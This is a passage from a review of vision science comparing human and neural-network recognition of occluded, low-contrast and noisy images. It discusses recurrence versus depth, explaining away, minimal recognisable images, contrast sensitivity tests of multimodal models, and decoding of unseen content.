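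Two other results weaken the link between recurrence and occlusion. B-K, a feedforward network, outperformed the recurrent network BT on four and five overlapping digits. Recurrence also helped with random pixel noise, although Spoerer and colleagues had predicted it would not, so the recurrent networks may have been more powerful in general.

Rajaei and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of 15 people's brains (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) while showing them pictures of objects. Each picture appeared for 34 ms with 0%, 60% or 80% of the object hidden, and a mask followed on half the trials. Without a mask, a classifier using the recordings could first distinguish between whole objects at 79 ms, and did so most accurately at 139 ms. For objects that were 60% hidden, these times were 123 and 199 ms. The mask removed the late peak in accuracy for partly hidden objects but had no significant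 effect on whole ones, either in the recordings or in people's answers.

A weaker signal might also take longer to detect, so Rajaei and colleagues tested whether occlusion only weakened the signal. If it did, a classifier trained on the clear recordings of whole objects should do well on partly hidden ones, and the reverse should work less well. They found no such asymmetry. Instead, the patterns for whole objects tended to match those for partly hidden objects at a shifted time, as if the same processing had happened later. The method has limits, because at 80% occlusion the classifier gave no significant result even though people still named the objects more often than chance.

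In the same study, AlexNet matched people on whole objects but did much worse than them on partly hidden ones, while a recurrent ResNet matched people on both. Under 60% occlusion, the two networks explained the brain data about equally well from 80 to 150 ms, but from 151 to 300 ms only the recurrent network explained part of the data that the other did not. Rajaei and colleagues think the key difference is the number of transformations each network applies to the image, since their recurrent network is equivalent to an extremely deep ResNet when unrolled. They did not rule out that a much deeper feedforward network would do as well.

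### Depth without loops

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility with 23 network architectures. They made their pictures from small gray photographs of T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots. In each picture, one item covered 50 to 75% of another, and both were randomly rotated and shifted. The main task was to name both items. The networks trained on such pictures from the start, unlike the feedforward models in some of the earlier comparisons.

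Among networks with the same number of layers, the standard recurrent ones beat the basic feedforward one. Extra weights do not explain this, because a recurrent network that Kang and colleagues ran for only one time step, so that its loops did nothing, was worse than all the others despite having just as many weights. Running a network for five steps instead of two also made it clearly better without adding weights.

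But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers, each with four times as many units as the basic one, outperformed most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best, which ran for ten steps. Across all the architectures, the number of parameters predicted accuracy only weakly. Computational depth predicted it well up to a depth of about eight, beyond which accuracy improved little.

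At each point on its way from input to output, a signal can either move up a layer or stay in the same layer for another time step. In a network with L layers and lateral loops that runs for T steps, the longest path therefore contains

D = L + (T − 1)

transformations. Four layers and ten steps give a depth of 13, which is about the depth of the twelve-layer feedforward network. On this measure, it is no surprise that the two performed alike. (Top-down connections can make the path much longer, because the signal can climb through the layers again at every step.)

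Leaving out the final readout, the same formula gives the feedforward networks in Spoerer and colleagues' 2017 digit experiments a depth of 2, and BL a depth of 5. BT and BLT had a depth of 8 because their top-down loops ran from the second layer to the first. Even the largest feedforward network was shallower than the recurrent ones, so matching the number of parameters did not make the comparison fair. But depth does not explain all the results in the table. BT was deeper than BL but did worse, and it did worse than B-K on five digits despite being four times as deep. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that performance also depends on how much of its surroundings a unit receives input from, which larger filters and lateral loops both increase.

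Kang and colleagues tested whether repetition itself was useful by forcing some layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do. The network performed slightly worse. They also report that, without this constraint, the network had probably not just learned a recurrent solution, since its layers had different weights.

In these experiments, networks did not need recurrent loops to recognise an object that was more than half hidden. But recurrent networks did far better than networks without loops that had the same number of parameters, which may matter a great deal to a brain with limited room for neurons and connections.

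Training also affects how well a network recognises partly hidden objects. Classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained only on whole objects lost about 20% in accuracy when the objects were covered. Classifiers trained only on heavily covered objects were more accurate on whole objects than on the covered ones they were trained on. If a network was never trained on partly hidden objects, a steep drop in its accuracy may therefore reflect that gap in training, whereas most people have seen such objects all their lives.

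### Explaining away the occluder

Kang and colleagues did find a behaviour they call explaining away, which recurrent networks tended to show and ordinary feedforward networks did not. The term comes from probability theory and means that when an observation has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less necessary.

Take an invented example. A shape looks like a boot with a piece missing. It is either a boot (90% likely beforehand) or some unfamiliar object that really has that outline (10%). An unfamiliar object would produce the odd outline 90% of the time. A boot would produce it 90% of the time if something stood in front of it, but only 1% of the time otherwise, and the chance of something being in front is 20%. Before the viewer knows about any occluder, a boot produces the outline with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, so

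P(boot | outline) = (0.9 × 0.188) / (0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.65

Once the viewer recognises a bag in front of the boot, 0.9 replaces 0.188 and the probability rises to 0.90. The visible part is the same as before, but its odd outline is no longer evidence against a boot.

Kang and colleagues tested whether naming the front item helps a network recognise the item partly hidden behind it. They compared two versions of each architecture, one that named only the back item and one that named both. Recurrent networks named the front item first, and nearly all of them recognised the back item better than when they named it alone. Feedforward networks named both at once and did slightly worse on the back item than when it was their only task. Naming the back item first did not help with the front item, which was in full view, so the extra training labels did not cause the improvement. Among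 recurrent networks of equal depth, those that named the front item first recognised the back item better than those that named the back item first.

The researchers then replaced a recurrent network's internal state after the first time step with the state it would have had if the front item had been different or at a different angle. The back item stayed the same. Recognition of the back item dropped significantly, most of all when they replaced the state of the lower layers, and recognition of the front item hardly changed. This shows that the network used what it had computed about the occluder, which the accuracy comparisons could only suggest.

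However, the effect does not require loops. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that named the front item from a middle layer and the back item from a later one. For all three base architectures, these networks recognised the back item better than versions that named it first, with depth held equal. The network needs to identify the occluder before the hidden object. Recurrent networks can easily follow this order, and feedforward networks can be designed to do so.

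The effect also appeared in CORnet-R, a recurrent member of the CORnet family. Kang and colleagues retrained ten copies on realistic computer-generated scenes in which one of ten kinds of object partly covered another, with a complex room in the background. The copies that named the occluder first were better at identifying the hidden object. This advantage shrank as the network ran for more steps but remained significant at every number of steps they tried.

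People cannot be told to ignore an occluder, so the human experiment tested whether seeing it beforehand helped. On each trial, participants saw a single object, then a scene with one object partly covering another, and had to name the one at the back. On half the trial types the single object was the occluder from the coming scene, and on the others it was a random object. After seeing the occluder, people were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% after seeing a random object, and answered about 40 ms faster.

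Ordinary priming, in which seeing an object makes it easier to process or makes people more likely to name it again, does not straightforwardly explain this result, since the right answer was always the other object. However, every trial included a first object, so part of the 4-point difference could come from an irrelevant object hurting performance rather than the occluder helping it. The experiment ran online, and only 41 of 182 participants passed the quality checks. It supports explaining away in people but cannot show whether they do it through feedback, and it used no masks that might have interrupted the process.

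A more literal way to explain away an occluder is to fill in what it hides. Kang and colleagues built a network called Recon-Net that filled in hidden items over five time steps, sometimes starting with the wrong kind of item and then correcting itself. A classifier that had never seen occlusion recognised the completed pictures almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded ones. Recon-Net also received a separate picture of the occluder, though a version without this gave similar results. Filling in a hidden item is also harder than naming it. The basic model still worked when the occluder was shifted and rotated, but did much worse when the hidden item itself moved. Engineers use the same strategy on photographs. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), a language model that accepts images describes the hidden parts of an object, an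 image generator draws them, and a third network classifies the result. This gave better recognition than methods that relied on the image generator's own knowledge.

### Whether networks make human mistakes

A network can recognise hidden objects as often as people do and still make its errors on different pictures. Maniquet and colleagues were mainly concerned with this possibility, and tested 15 networks on their 16 manipulations and on unaltered objects. Nine networks had lateral or top-down loops, or both, and ran for five time steps. The six feedforward networks included deeper versions of two small ones, added to control for size. None received a mask, and their training included natural backgrounds but not the deletions, blobs or holes used in the test.

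Larger networks were more accurate (r = 0.69 between accuracy and the number of parameters). Loops made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for size, even though one would expect them to help most on the difficult pictures. VGG16, a large, purely feedforward network, was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. How hard each manipulation was for the larger networks also matched more closely how hard it was for people, and VGG16 had the highest correlation, at 0.85.

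Maniquet and colleagues emphasise the number of parameters, whereas Kang and colleagues found that it mattered little compared with depth. The two results are compatible. In the study by Maniquet and colleagues, the larger feedforward networks were larger mainly because they had more layers, so the apparent effect of size may have been an effect of depth. Kang and colleagues varied the two more independently, by widening some networks and running others for longer. Fifteen networks are also too few to rule out a modest benefit of loops.

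The researchers also counted how often people and each network gave each wrong answer for each category, then correlated each network's counts with the human ones. More surprisingly, the larger recurrent networks matched human mistakes less well (r = −0.84), so a recurrent network could become more accurate while its mistakes became less like people's. Feedforward networks showed no such decline, and two of them, VGG16 and a deepened CORnet, matched people about as well as the noise in the human data allowed.

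If a mask removes recurrent processing in people, recurrent networks should match human mistakes better when people see no mask. Their average match was 0.30 without a mask and 0.15 with one, as predicted, but feedforward networks matched better in both conditions, at 0.36 and 0.30. The recurrent networks may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers read their answers at only one time step. In masking studies with other networks, the number of steps that best matched people depended on how long people had seen the picture.

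The human results are open to the same ceiling objection as earlier masking studies. The mask significantly reduced accuracy only for manipulations on which people scored below 90%. Maniquet and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising those pictures requires recurrent processing. The correlation between a manipulation's average response time and the effect of the mask (r = 0.92) does not settle whether they are right, because people respond slowly to hard pictures for many reasons.

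### Occlusion in multimodal models

Models that accept images and answer in words can be asked broader questions about occlusion than which object is present. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested 22 of these models on questions about occlusion in images and found that they did much worse than people. Larger models did not close the gap, and neither did a "thinking" process, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Such reasoning adds many serial steps, so one might expect it to help if depth were all that mattered. It may not help because the part of the model that processes the image has already lost the relevant details.

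*CAPTURe* (2025) tested whether models can continue a pattern behind an occluder. GPT-4o and three other models had to count the objects in a partly covered regular arrangement. People made very few errors. The models counted poorly even when nothing was covered, and did worse with an occluder. Telling them where the hidden objects were improved their counts, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the hidden part as well as counting.

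Better models have since been released, so these scores are of little use in judging the best current systems. The tests also set no limit on viewing time, and they measure reasoning about a scene, so a model could recognise a half-hidden cup and still miscount a row of them.

### Minimal recognisable images

On average, human recognition declines gradually as more of an object is hidden. Tang and colleagues report two unmasked results, 80% correct with about 35% of an object visible and 59% with about 10%. A Weibull curve through these points, assuming 20% chance performance and no lapses, has a shape parameter b of about 0.6, which makes it more gradual than the curve of either invented observer in the first section. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after seeing the occluder was 79% for the least hidden third of trials, 78% for the middle third and 72% for the most hidden. The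 network studies by Rajaei and colleagues and by Maniquet and colleagues used only two levels of occlusion besides the whole object, which is too few to estimate a slope.

As with masking, average accuracy can fall gradually even when recognition of each picture fails suddenly. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* by tracking individual images. They started with a recognisable picture and repeatedly cropped it slightly or lowered its resolution, until more than half of the people who saw it could no longer name the object. Thousands of people took part, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. The procedure found minimal recognisable images, which people can still identify although they fail on slightly smaller or coarser versions.

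At that limit, a tiny further reduction made the image much harder for people to recognise. The recognition gap is the proportion of people who recognise the minimal image minus the proportion who recognise a reduced version of it. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision models of the time, tested on the same pairs of images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

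The procedure can produce a small gap. If accuracy fell by 5 points with every reduction, the last recognisable image would score just above 50% and the next one just below. But Ullman and colleagues calculated the gap using the hardest of several reduced versions, which makes it larger.

Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, point out that the comparison was also asymmetric, because the search found the limits of human recognition and machines were then tested there. Two observers can have equally steep curves with different thresholds, so a small step at one observer's threshold can fall on a flat part of the other's curve. The models might have had similarly sharp drops in recognition elsewhere. An earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues is consistent with this. Images chosen for a network gave the network a moderately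 large gap and people a small one.

Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with BagNet-33, a feedforward network that can classify very small patches, as the observer. They cropped or coarsened each image until the probability the network gave to the right category dropped below 0.5. They were stricter than Ullman and colleagues in one respect, because they calculated the gap from the reduced version that was easiest for the network. On the original images, the average gap was 0.99. The network was as sensitive as people to a small loss of information, but it depended on different information.

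One reason may be that networks depend on smaller details. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, which also searched for minimal images, suggests that the features the tested networks needed covered at most about 4 to 5% of the picture. If a network relies on a patch of texture, a crop that makes the shape unrecognisable to a person may leave that patch intact.

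The figure of 0.99 should not be read as a steeper fall than the human 0.71, because the two gaps measure different things. The human one counts how many people are right, and the network's compares the probabilities that one network assigns. With two categories, that probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where d is the difference between the scores for the right and wrong categories and k is a scaling factor that depends on how the network was trained. Suppose a crop changes d from 0.5 to −0.5. With k = 1, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38, a gap of 0.24. With k = 10, it falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a gap of 0.99. The evidence and the answers are the same in both cases, and only the network's confidence differs.

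A single network with no internal noise gives the same answer every time it sees a given crop, so its answers for one image switch from right to wrong at some crop instead of declining gradually. The human result is more remarkable because so many different people failed at the same step. A closer equivalent to the human experiment would be to train many networks separately, run the search on all of them together, and count how many still recognise each crop.

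In the experiment by Funke and colleagues, BagNet-33 abruptly lost recognition of single images even though it has no loops, so such a loss is not evidence of recurrence, and still less of ignition. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, a summary of the human research, Ullman's group at the Weizmann Institute proposes that an image first activates a few candidate categories, and that a second stage then checks each one against the details. A check that either succeeds or fails could make recognition stop abruptly, and it might well use feedback. But the recognition gap does not measure timing, and a search that only removes information cannot test for hysteresis, in which recognition returns at a different point from where it was lost.

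## Contrast and noise thresholds in networks

In the occlusion experiments, networks only had to name an object, which they were trained to do. Contrast experiments often require the more basic judgement of whether an image contains any pattern at all, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "nothing there". Researchers therefore add a rule that converts the network's activity into a yes or no. Different rules give different thresholds and slopes, so two studies can reach different conclusions about how humanlike a network is partly because they used different rules.

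### Reading a threshold from a network

The contrast of a grating, a pattern of blurred stripes, is the difference between its brightest and darkest points divided by twice its average brightness. It is 0 for a blank field and 1 for the strongest possible stripes. The contrast people need to see a grating depends on the width of its stripes. Roelofzen, Daghlian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*, describe the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) as the lowest contrast a person can perceive at each spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is the number of cycles, each a light stripe and a dark one, per degree of the visual field. Researchers usually plot the inverse of this threshold, so a high point on the curve means people can see a faint pattern. The human curve peaks at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree.

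One way to measure a CSF in a network is to compare its activity for a faint pattern with its activity for a blank field. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, treat the activity values for the two images as vectors F_T and F_R and calculate the angle between them:

S = (1/π) arccos(F_T · F_R / (|F_T| |F_R|))

S is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. This method needs no extra training, but the researcher still has to decide how large S must be for the pattern to count as detected. The distance also doesn't determine a slope, because S² ranks every pair of images in the same order as S but quadruples when S doubles. In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023), one learned distance grew almost linearly as a pattern's contrast increased, while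 another rose extremely sharply on one background and behaved quite differently on others.

Another method is to train a small classifier to make the decision. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, kept the weights of 240 networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on their activity to pick which of two natural images had more contrast. They then tested it on pairs of images in which only one contained a grating. Contrast sensitivity resembled the human curve in all the architectures they tested, though at different depths. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise matched it most closely.

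The two-choice task affects the threshold. In signal detection theory, an unbiased observer needs a d′ of about 1.35 to be right 75% of the time in a yes-or-no task, but only about 0.95 when choosing between two images. If d′ grows in proportion to contrast, the yes-or-no threshold is about 40% higher for the same observer. Bias can also affect the measured threshold. In the code of an online tutorial on this method, *Probing by linear classifiers*, the grating is always the second image of the test pair, so a classifier biased toward answering "second" would seem more sensitive than it is.

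Multimodal models can answer a question about the image directly. This removes the need to choose a distance measure or add a classifier, but the measured threshold again depends on the response criterion. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the evidence kc plus random noise with median zero exceeds a criterion m, where c is the contrast and k is how strongly the model responds to it. It then answers "yes" half the time at c = m/k, so doubling m doubles the threshold even though the evidence is the same.

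Cai and colleagues object that using a classifier trained to compare contrasts biases the result. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues agree, and add that using a distance measure assumes that perception corresponds to differences in activity. Both objections are reasonable, but no readout is neutral. Akbarinia and colleagues say that deep networks model the human CSF faithfully, while Cai and colleagues found no network that followed it. The studies used different models as well as different readouts, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the readout.

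### Where a network's slope comes from

A network without internal noise changes its answer abruptly when a researcher slowly raises the contrast of a single grating, as BagNet-33 does with cropped pictures. Plotting the network's answers against contrast gives a gradual curve only if something varies between trials.

Often the variation comes from the images. The tutorial tests gratings at 13 angles and measures the proportion that the classifier gets right at each contrast. The slope depends on how much the thresholds differ between gratings, so a more varied set of images would give the same network a shallower slope. People's answers also vary when they see the same image repeatedly, so a human slope reflects noise inside the observer as well as differences among images.

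Researchers can also add noise to each image. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, simulated a camera whose pixels each caught about 300 photons on average. Because photon counts vary at random, the same faint pattern produced a slightly different image each time. They compared ResNet-18 with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible decision given the exact pattern and the statistics of the noise. For a faint grating, the formula they use for the ideal observer's sensitivity simplifies to approximately

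d′ = c√(nN/2)

where c is the contrast, n is the average number of photons per pixel and N is the number of pixels. Four times as many photons halve the threshold, so an experimenter can move the threshold by changing the light level. The steepness does not change in the same way. When d′ is proportional to contrast, more noise only stretches the contrast axis, and the Weibull shape parameter b stays at roughly 1.2 to 1.4. That is much more gradual than the steep observer with b = 3 in the first section's invented example.

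ResNet-18's contrast sensitivity was only 2.9% lower on average than the ideal observer's for gratings and 5.9% lower for faces. A linear classifier working on the same noisy images was 63% less sensitive than the ideal observer, so its threshold was about 2.7 times as high. The classifier did worse because it had not learned the best weights, not because it was linear. The ideal observer's rule is also linear, since it multiplies each pixel's photon count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high threshold can therefore result from a poorly trained readout even when the information is present in the input.

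ResNet-18's near-perfect match to the ideal observer did not extend to some irregular textures, for which its sensitivity was about a third of the ideal observer's and no better than the linear classifier's. Reith and Wandell trained the network separately at every contrast, so each point on its curve comes from a different set of weights, whereas a person uses the same visual system on every trial.

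### Detection on a blank field and under a mask

Cai and colleagues tested 45 models. Most were foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images and then used as a basis for many tasks. The models included versions of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Six of the nine tests involved detecting gratings or filtered noise on a blank field, with patterns that differed in spatial frequency, colour, brightness or size. Two others tested contrast masking, and one tested the appearance of patterns well above threshold.

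For detection, the human reference was the CSF model in *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024). Cai and colleagues took contrasts between half and twice the human threshold at each spatial frequency and calculated how well the size of S ranked them. A score of 1 means patterns equally far above or below the human threshold produce equal differences in the network, whatever their spatial frequency. The score therefore compares the shape of the sensitivity curve, but it does not determine the slope of the network's threshold or test whether that threshold falls at the same contrast as a person's.

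Comparing frequencies also requires a conversion, because a network's input has no size in degrees. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, as for a typical monitor, and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. Another value would shift the network's curve along the frequency axis. Converting time steps to milliseconds poses a similar but more serious problem.

None of the models matched the human detection curve. DINOv2's curve had a roughly similar hump, but OpenCLIP's response across frequencies was irregular. All the models that Cai and colleagues examined in detail lost sensitivity in dim images faster than people do. Most of the models, like people, were more sensitive to larger patterns, but only DINOv2's sensitivity increased with size at roughly the human rate.

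In the masking tests, the reference image contained a mask and the test image contained the same mask plus a faint target grating. The mask was either a patch of noise or another grating whose stripes lined up with the target's. People need more contrast to detect the target as the mask gets stronger. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the slope of this increase, especially with the noise mask. Some of their versions matched the human data at least as well as a program designed to model human vision. Other models showed no strong match.

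Cai and colleagues suggest that training images explain the difference between the two kinds of test. Photographs often contain overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible stripes on a uniform background, so a network has more opportunity to learn about masking. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training images. Other models trained on large image collections matched people poorly, and scores varied considerably among versions of the same model. There may also be a simpler reason: near the human detection threshold, some models responded identically to the pattern and the blank field, while masking tests mostly use patterns well above that threshold, where the networks respond more strongly.

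In people, detection and masking are closely related. Ashraf and colleagues note that human masking results for different patterns align when each contrast is divided by its detection threshold. A network that matches the human masking curve but not the human detection curve lacks this relation, so its masking may have a different basis.

The last test concerned contrast constancy. Although people need more contrast to detect very fine or very broad stripes, high-contrast patterns appear to have about the same contrast at all spatial frequencies. Objects therefore look much the same as a viewer moves closer or further away. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP partly showed this constancy, but both responded too weakly to stripes broader than one cycle per degree. They matched people better on easily visible patterns than on the hard-to-see patterns that threshold experiments study.

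### The dipper effect

When a mask is barely visible and its stripes line up with the target's, people detect the target at a lower contrast than on a blank field. This is called the dipper effect because the curve of target threshold against mask contrast dips before it rises. The dip disappears when the mask is noise.

A common explanation is that the visual system's response to contrast is S-shaped. Take an invented system with the response

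R(c) = c²/(1 + c²)

in arbitrary units, and suppose that it detects a target when the target raises R by 0.2. These are the target contrasts it needs:

| Mask contrast | Target contrast needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 |

A faint mask moves the system onto the steep part of its response curve, where a small addition has a large effect, while a strong mask moves it to the flat part, where even a large addition has little effect. The calculation uses no time steps or loops, so a dipper effect in a network is not evidence of either.

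Feedforward networks do produce such a dip. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on 34 quality metrics, which are programs that estimate how different two images look. Some of them measure the distance between the activity that two images produce in AlexNet or VGG. These network-based metrics showed a clear dip with the aligned grating, although no one had trained them on masking data. The dip occurred at higher contrasts than in people.

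These metrics also matched the human masking data much better than the detection data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AlexNet version of the LPIPS metric scored 0.88 with a grating mask and 0.84 with a noise mask, but only 0.39 for detection on a blank field. AlexNet and VGG were trained to classify photographs, so a human-like masking curve can arise as a by-product of learning to recognise objects. None of the 34 metrics reproduced contrast constancy, so a metric can match human masking without reproducing that property.

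### Asking a language model

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues put their yes-or-no question about filtered noise to multimodal models in 25 wordings, with ten different noise images for each combination of wording, frequency and contrast. They fitted a Weibull function to the proportion of "yes" answers, separately for each wording and spatial frequency, and took the 50% point as the threshold. Averaging over the wordings gave each model's CSF, which they compared with a standard human curve. In the table, the correlation measures similarity in shape, and the error measures how far the sensitivities themselves differ:

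| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose sensitivity curves were most human-like in shape also had the largest errors, and LLaVA-1.5, which had the smallest error, was only moderately similar in shape. The larger Qwen model's curve was less human-like in shape than the smaller one's, so size doesn't explain the ranking. Nearly all the errors are close to 130, possibly because most of the models were so much less sensitive than people that differences among them hardly affected the error. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report that the models were mainly too insensitive to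 broad stripes, and that some were more sensitive than people to fine ones.

The InternVL2.5 models' answers depended most on the wording of the question. LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent, but consistency alone does not show good vision, because a model that always said "yes" would be perfectly consistent. Some rewordings also changed the meaning of the question. A careful person could well say that filtered noise contains "a noise" but not "a motif", so part of the instability may be a sensible response to different questions. The curve for one wording reflects variation among noise images, and any average over wordings also reflects how the models use language.

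The thresholds had some connection to recognition. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of spatial frequencies at a time from photographs and tested InternVL3 2B and 8B on them. Accuracy fell most when the removed frequencies were those to which the model was most sensitive. Adding noise at those frequencies also reduced accuracy most. The yes-or-no answers therefore seem to partly reflect the visual information these two models use.

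*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared newer models' judgements of contrast in clearly visible images with a human scale. Qwen and Gemini ordered the images much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.79. Claude and Grok both reached 0.54, which was not significant, and InternVL reached 0.14. The p-values correspond to a comparison of about seven images, so a few different judgements could change the ranking. The study did not measure thresholds, and a model can order strong contrasts correctly while failing to detect weak ones.

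### Recognising objects in noise

Noise thresholds are easier to compare with the occlusion results, because the observer has to name an object. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, showed 20 people and eight feedforward networks 800 photographs from 16 categories. They mixed each photograph with noise, on a scale from 0 for noise alone to 1 for a clean picture. One kind of noise gave each pixel its own random value. The other kind was correlated across neighbouring pixels, which produced irregular blotches with the same mix of spatial frequencies as a natural image. The threshold was the point on the scale at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower threshold means better recognition:

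| Observers | Pixel noise | Blotchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks needed a much clearer picture than people did, and they had more trouble with pixel noise, the kind people found easier. Averaging over neighbouring pixels would remove much of this noise, but the standard networks had evidently not learned to do this effectively. Most of them lost accuracy abruptly between 0.6 and 0.4 on the scale, a range in which people stayed accurate. Recognition in feedforward networks can therefore fail abruptly, but Jang and colleagues compared thresholds rather than slopes, so their analysis does not show whether people's accuracy fell more gradually at lower levels.

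They then trained one of the networks, VGG-19, on noisy pictures. Training on only very noisy pictures made the network worse at recognising clean ones, so they mixed the two. After this training, pixel noise became easier for the network than blotchy noise, as it is for people, and the network's thresholds for both were lower than those of all 20 participants.

In a second experiment, photographs slowly emerged from pixel noise, and 20 people pressed a key when they thought they recognised the object, which gave a human threshold for each picture. These thresholds correlated weakly with those of a standard VGG-19 (r = 0.24) and much more strongly with those of the noise-trained version (r = 0.53). The standard network had received an equal amount of extra training on clean pictures, so practice with the categories does not explain the difference. Still, the noise-trained network accounted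 for only about 28% of the variation in human thresholds among pictures. The average thresholds of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so much of what makes a picture easy or hard for people remained unexplained.

The people also had far more time than the network. A picture took four seconds to reach 0.25 on the scale, which left ample time for recurrent processing, while VGG-19 made a single pass over each still image. The network predicted part of the human pattern without recurrent processing, but the rest might well depend on it.

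Noise training changed little in the first three layers. From the fourth layer onwards, it made the network's response to a noisy picture more like its response to the clean version. From that layer on, brain scans of eight people also matched the noise-trained network better than the standard one. Jang and colleagues infer that the network learned to combine early signals better rather than to filter the image differently at the start. They suggest that people also learn to cope with visual noise, and point out that children get much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five.

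Their networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the failure of standard training may not apply to current models. Cai and colleagues cite other research showing that the gap between people and networks on distorted images was already shrinking in 2021. More recent work still finds that thresholds depend on training. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models* combined the first five layers of AlexNet with a simple decision layer and trained the network to tell which way a grating was tilted. Training improved its performance at almost every combination of contrast and noise. The network had no loops, so practice can lower a contrast threshold without them.

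### Matching people without recurrence

Some tolerance to low contrast may arise very early in a network. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) found that VGG-16 coped well with reduced contrast while two other networks did not. It traced VGG-16's tolerance to a layer just before the network first pools the outputs of neighbouring units. That layer reacted strongly to changes in contrast and seemed to keep them from reaching later layers. Early processing may therefore explain a human-like contrast threshold, and learning from suitable images may explain a human-like noise threshold. Neither explanation requires recurrence, so a match on these tests mainly shows that a network has learned to keep and discard some of the same visual information as people.

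It shows even less about backward masking, because contrast masking never requires a network to process an earlier image despite interference from a later one. The two limits also seem to differ in people, since low contrast impaired fast eye movements in the experiment by Crouzet and colleagues, but backward masking did not. Contrast therefore limits the first sweep of visual signals, the part of human vision that a feedforward network most resembles.

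Later processing can still matter for people at a contrast or noise threshold. Sergent and colleagues found two distinct groups of trials for sounds near the limit of hearing. A network that always gives the same output to the same image cannot show this split. Adding noise to the images would make its output vary, but the researcher would have to check whether the network turns small differences in the input into two distinct states or only reproduces that variation in its output.

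## Looking inside networks for signs of access

Accuracy curves show only a network's answers, but researchers can also record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, which nobody can yet do in a human brain. Several groups have used such recordings to look for signs of conscious access, or of the ignition that workspace theory links to it. Much of what they found would also appear in a network with no access-like dynamics, so it helps to compare each result with what such a network would have done.

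### Information that survives a wrong answer

Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, scanned seven people who were looking at pictures they often could not see. Mei and Soto (2025) reanalysed the data in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*. Each person completed 1,728 trials over six days. On each trial, a picture appeared briefly between two 200 ms bursts of noise. Participants said whether it showed something animate or inanimate, then whether they had had no experience of it, a brief glimpse or a clear experience. A program kept adjusting how long the pictures appeared so that people would miss many of them. The average duration was 25 ms on trials where participants reported no experience and 47 ms on trials where they reported a clear one.

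On the trials with no experience, four of the seven people were no better than chance at telling animate from inanimate. Mei and colleagues could still decode the category from activity in visual, parietal and frontal areas. Classifiers trained on seen pictures also worked on unseen ones, so the brain represented the two in partly the same way.

Mei's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains* (2022), reports that in simulations with convolutional networks, a decoder could recover the class of a noisy image from a network's hidden layers even when the network itself failed to classify it.

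This can have a mundane cause. Suppose a hidden unit responds with 3 to animals and 1 to objects, and the output layer outputs "animal" whenever the response exceeds 2. Suppose noise then weakens the responses to 1.2 and 0.8. The network now classifies every picture as an object and is right half the time, which is chance. A new decoder with its cut-off at 1 classifies every picture correctly, because the hidden unit still responds differently to animals and objects. The output layer fails because its cut-off was suited to clean images.

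A feedforward network with no access-like dynamics can therefore perform at chance while containing rich internal information. The simulation is still useful because it shows that this combination can occur in a very simple system, so a brain that does the same needs no special mechanism for unconscious vision.

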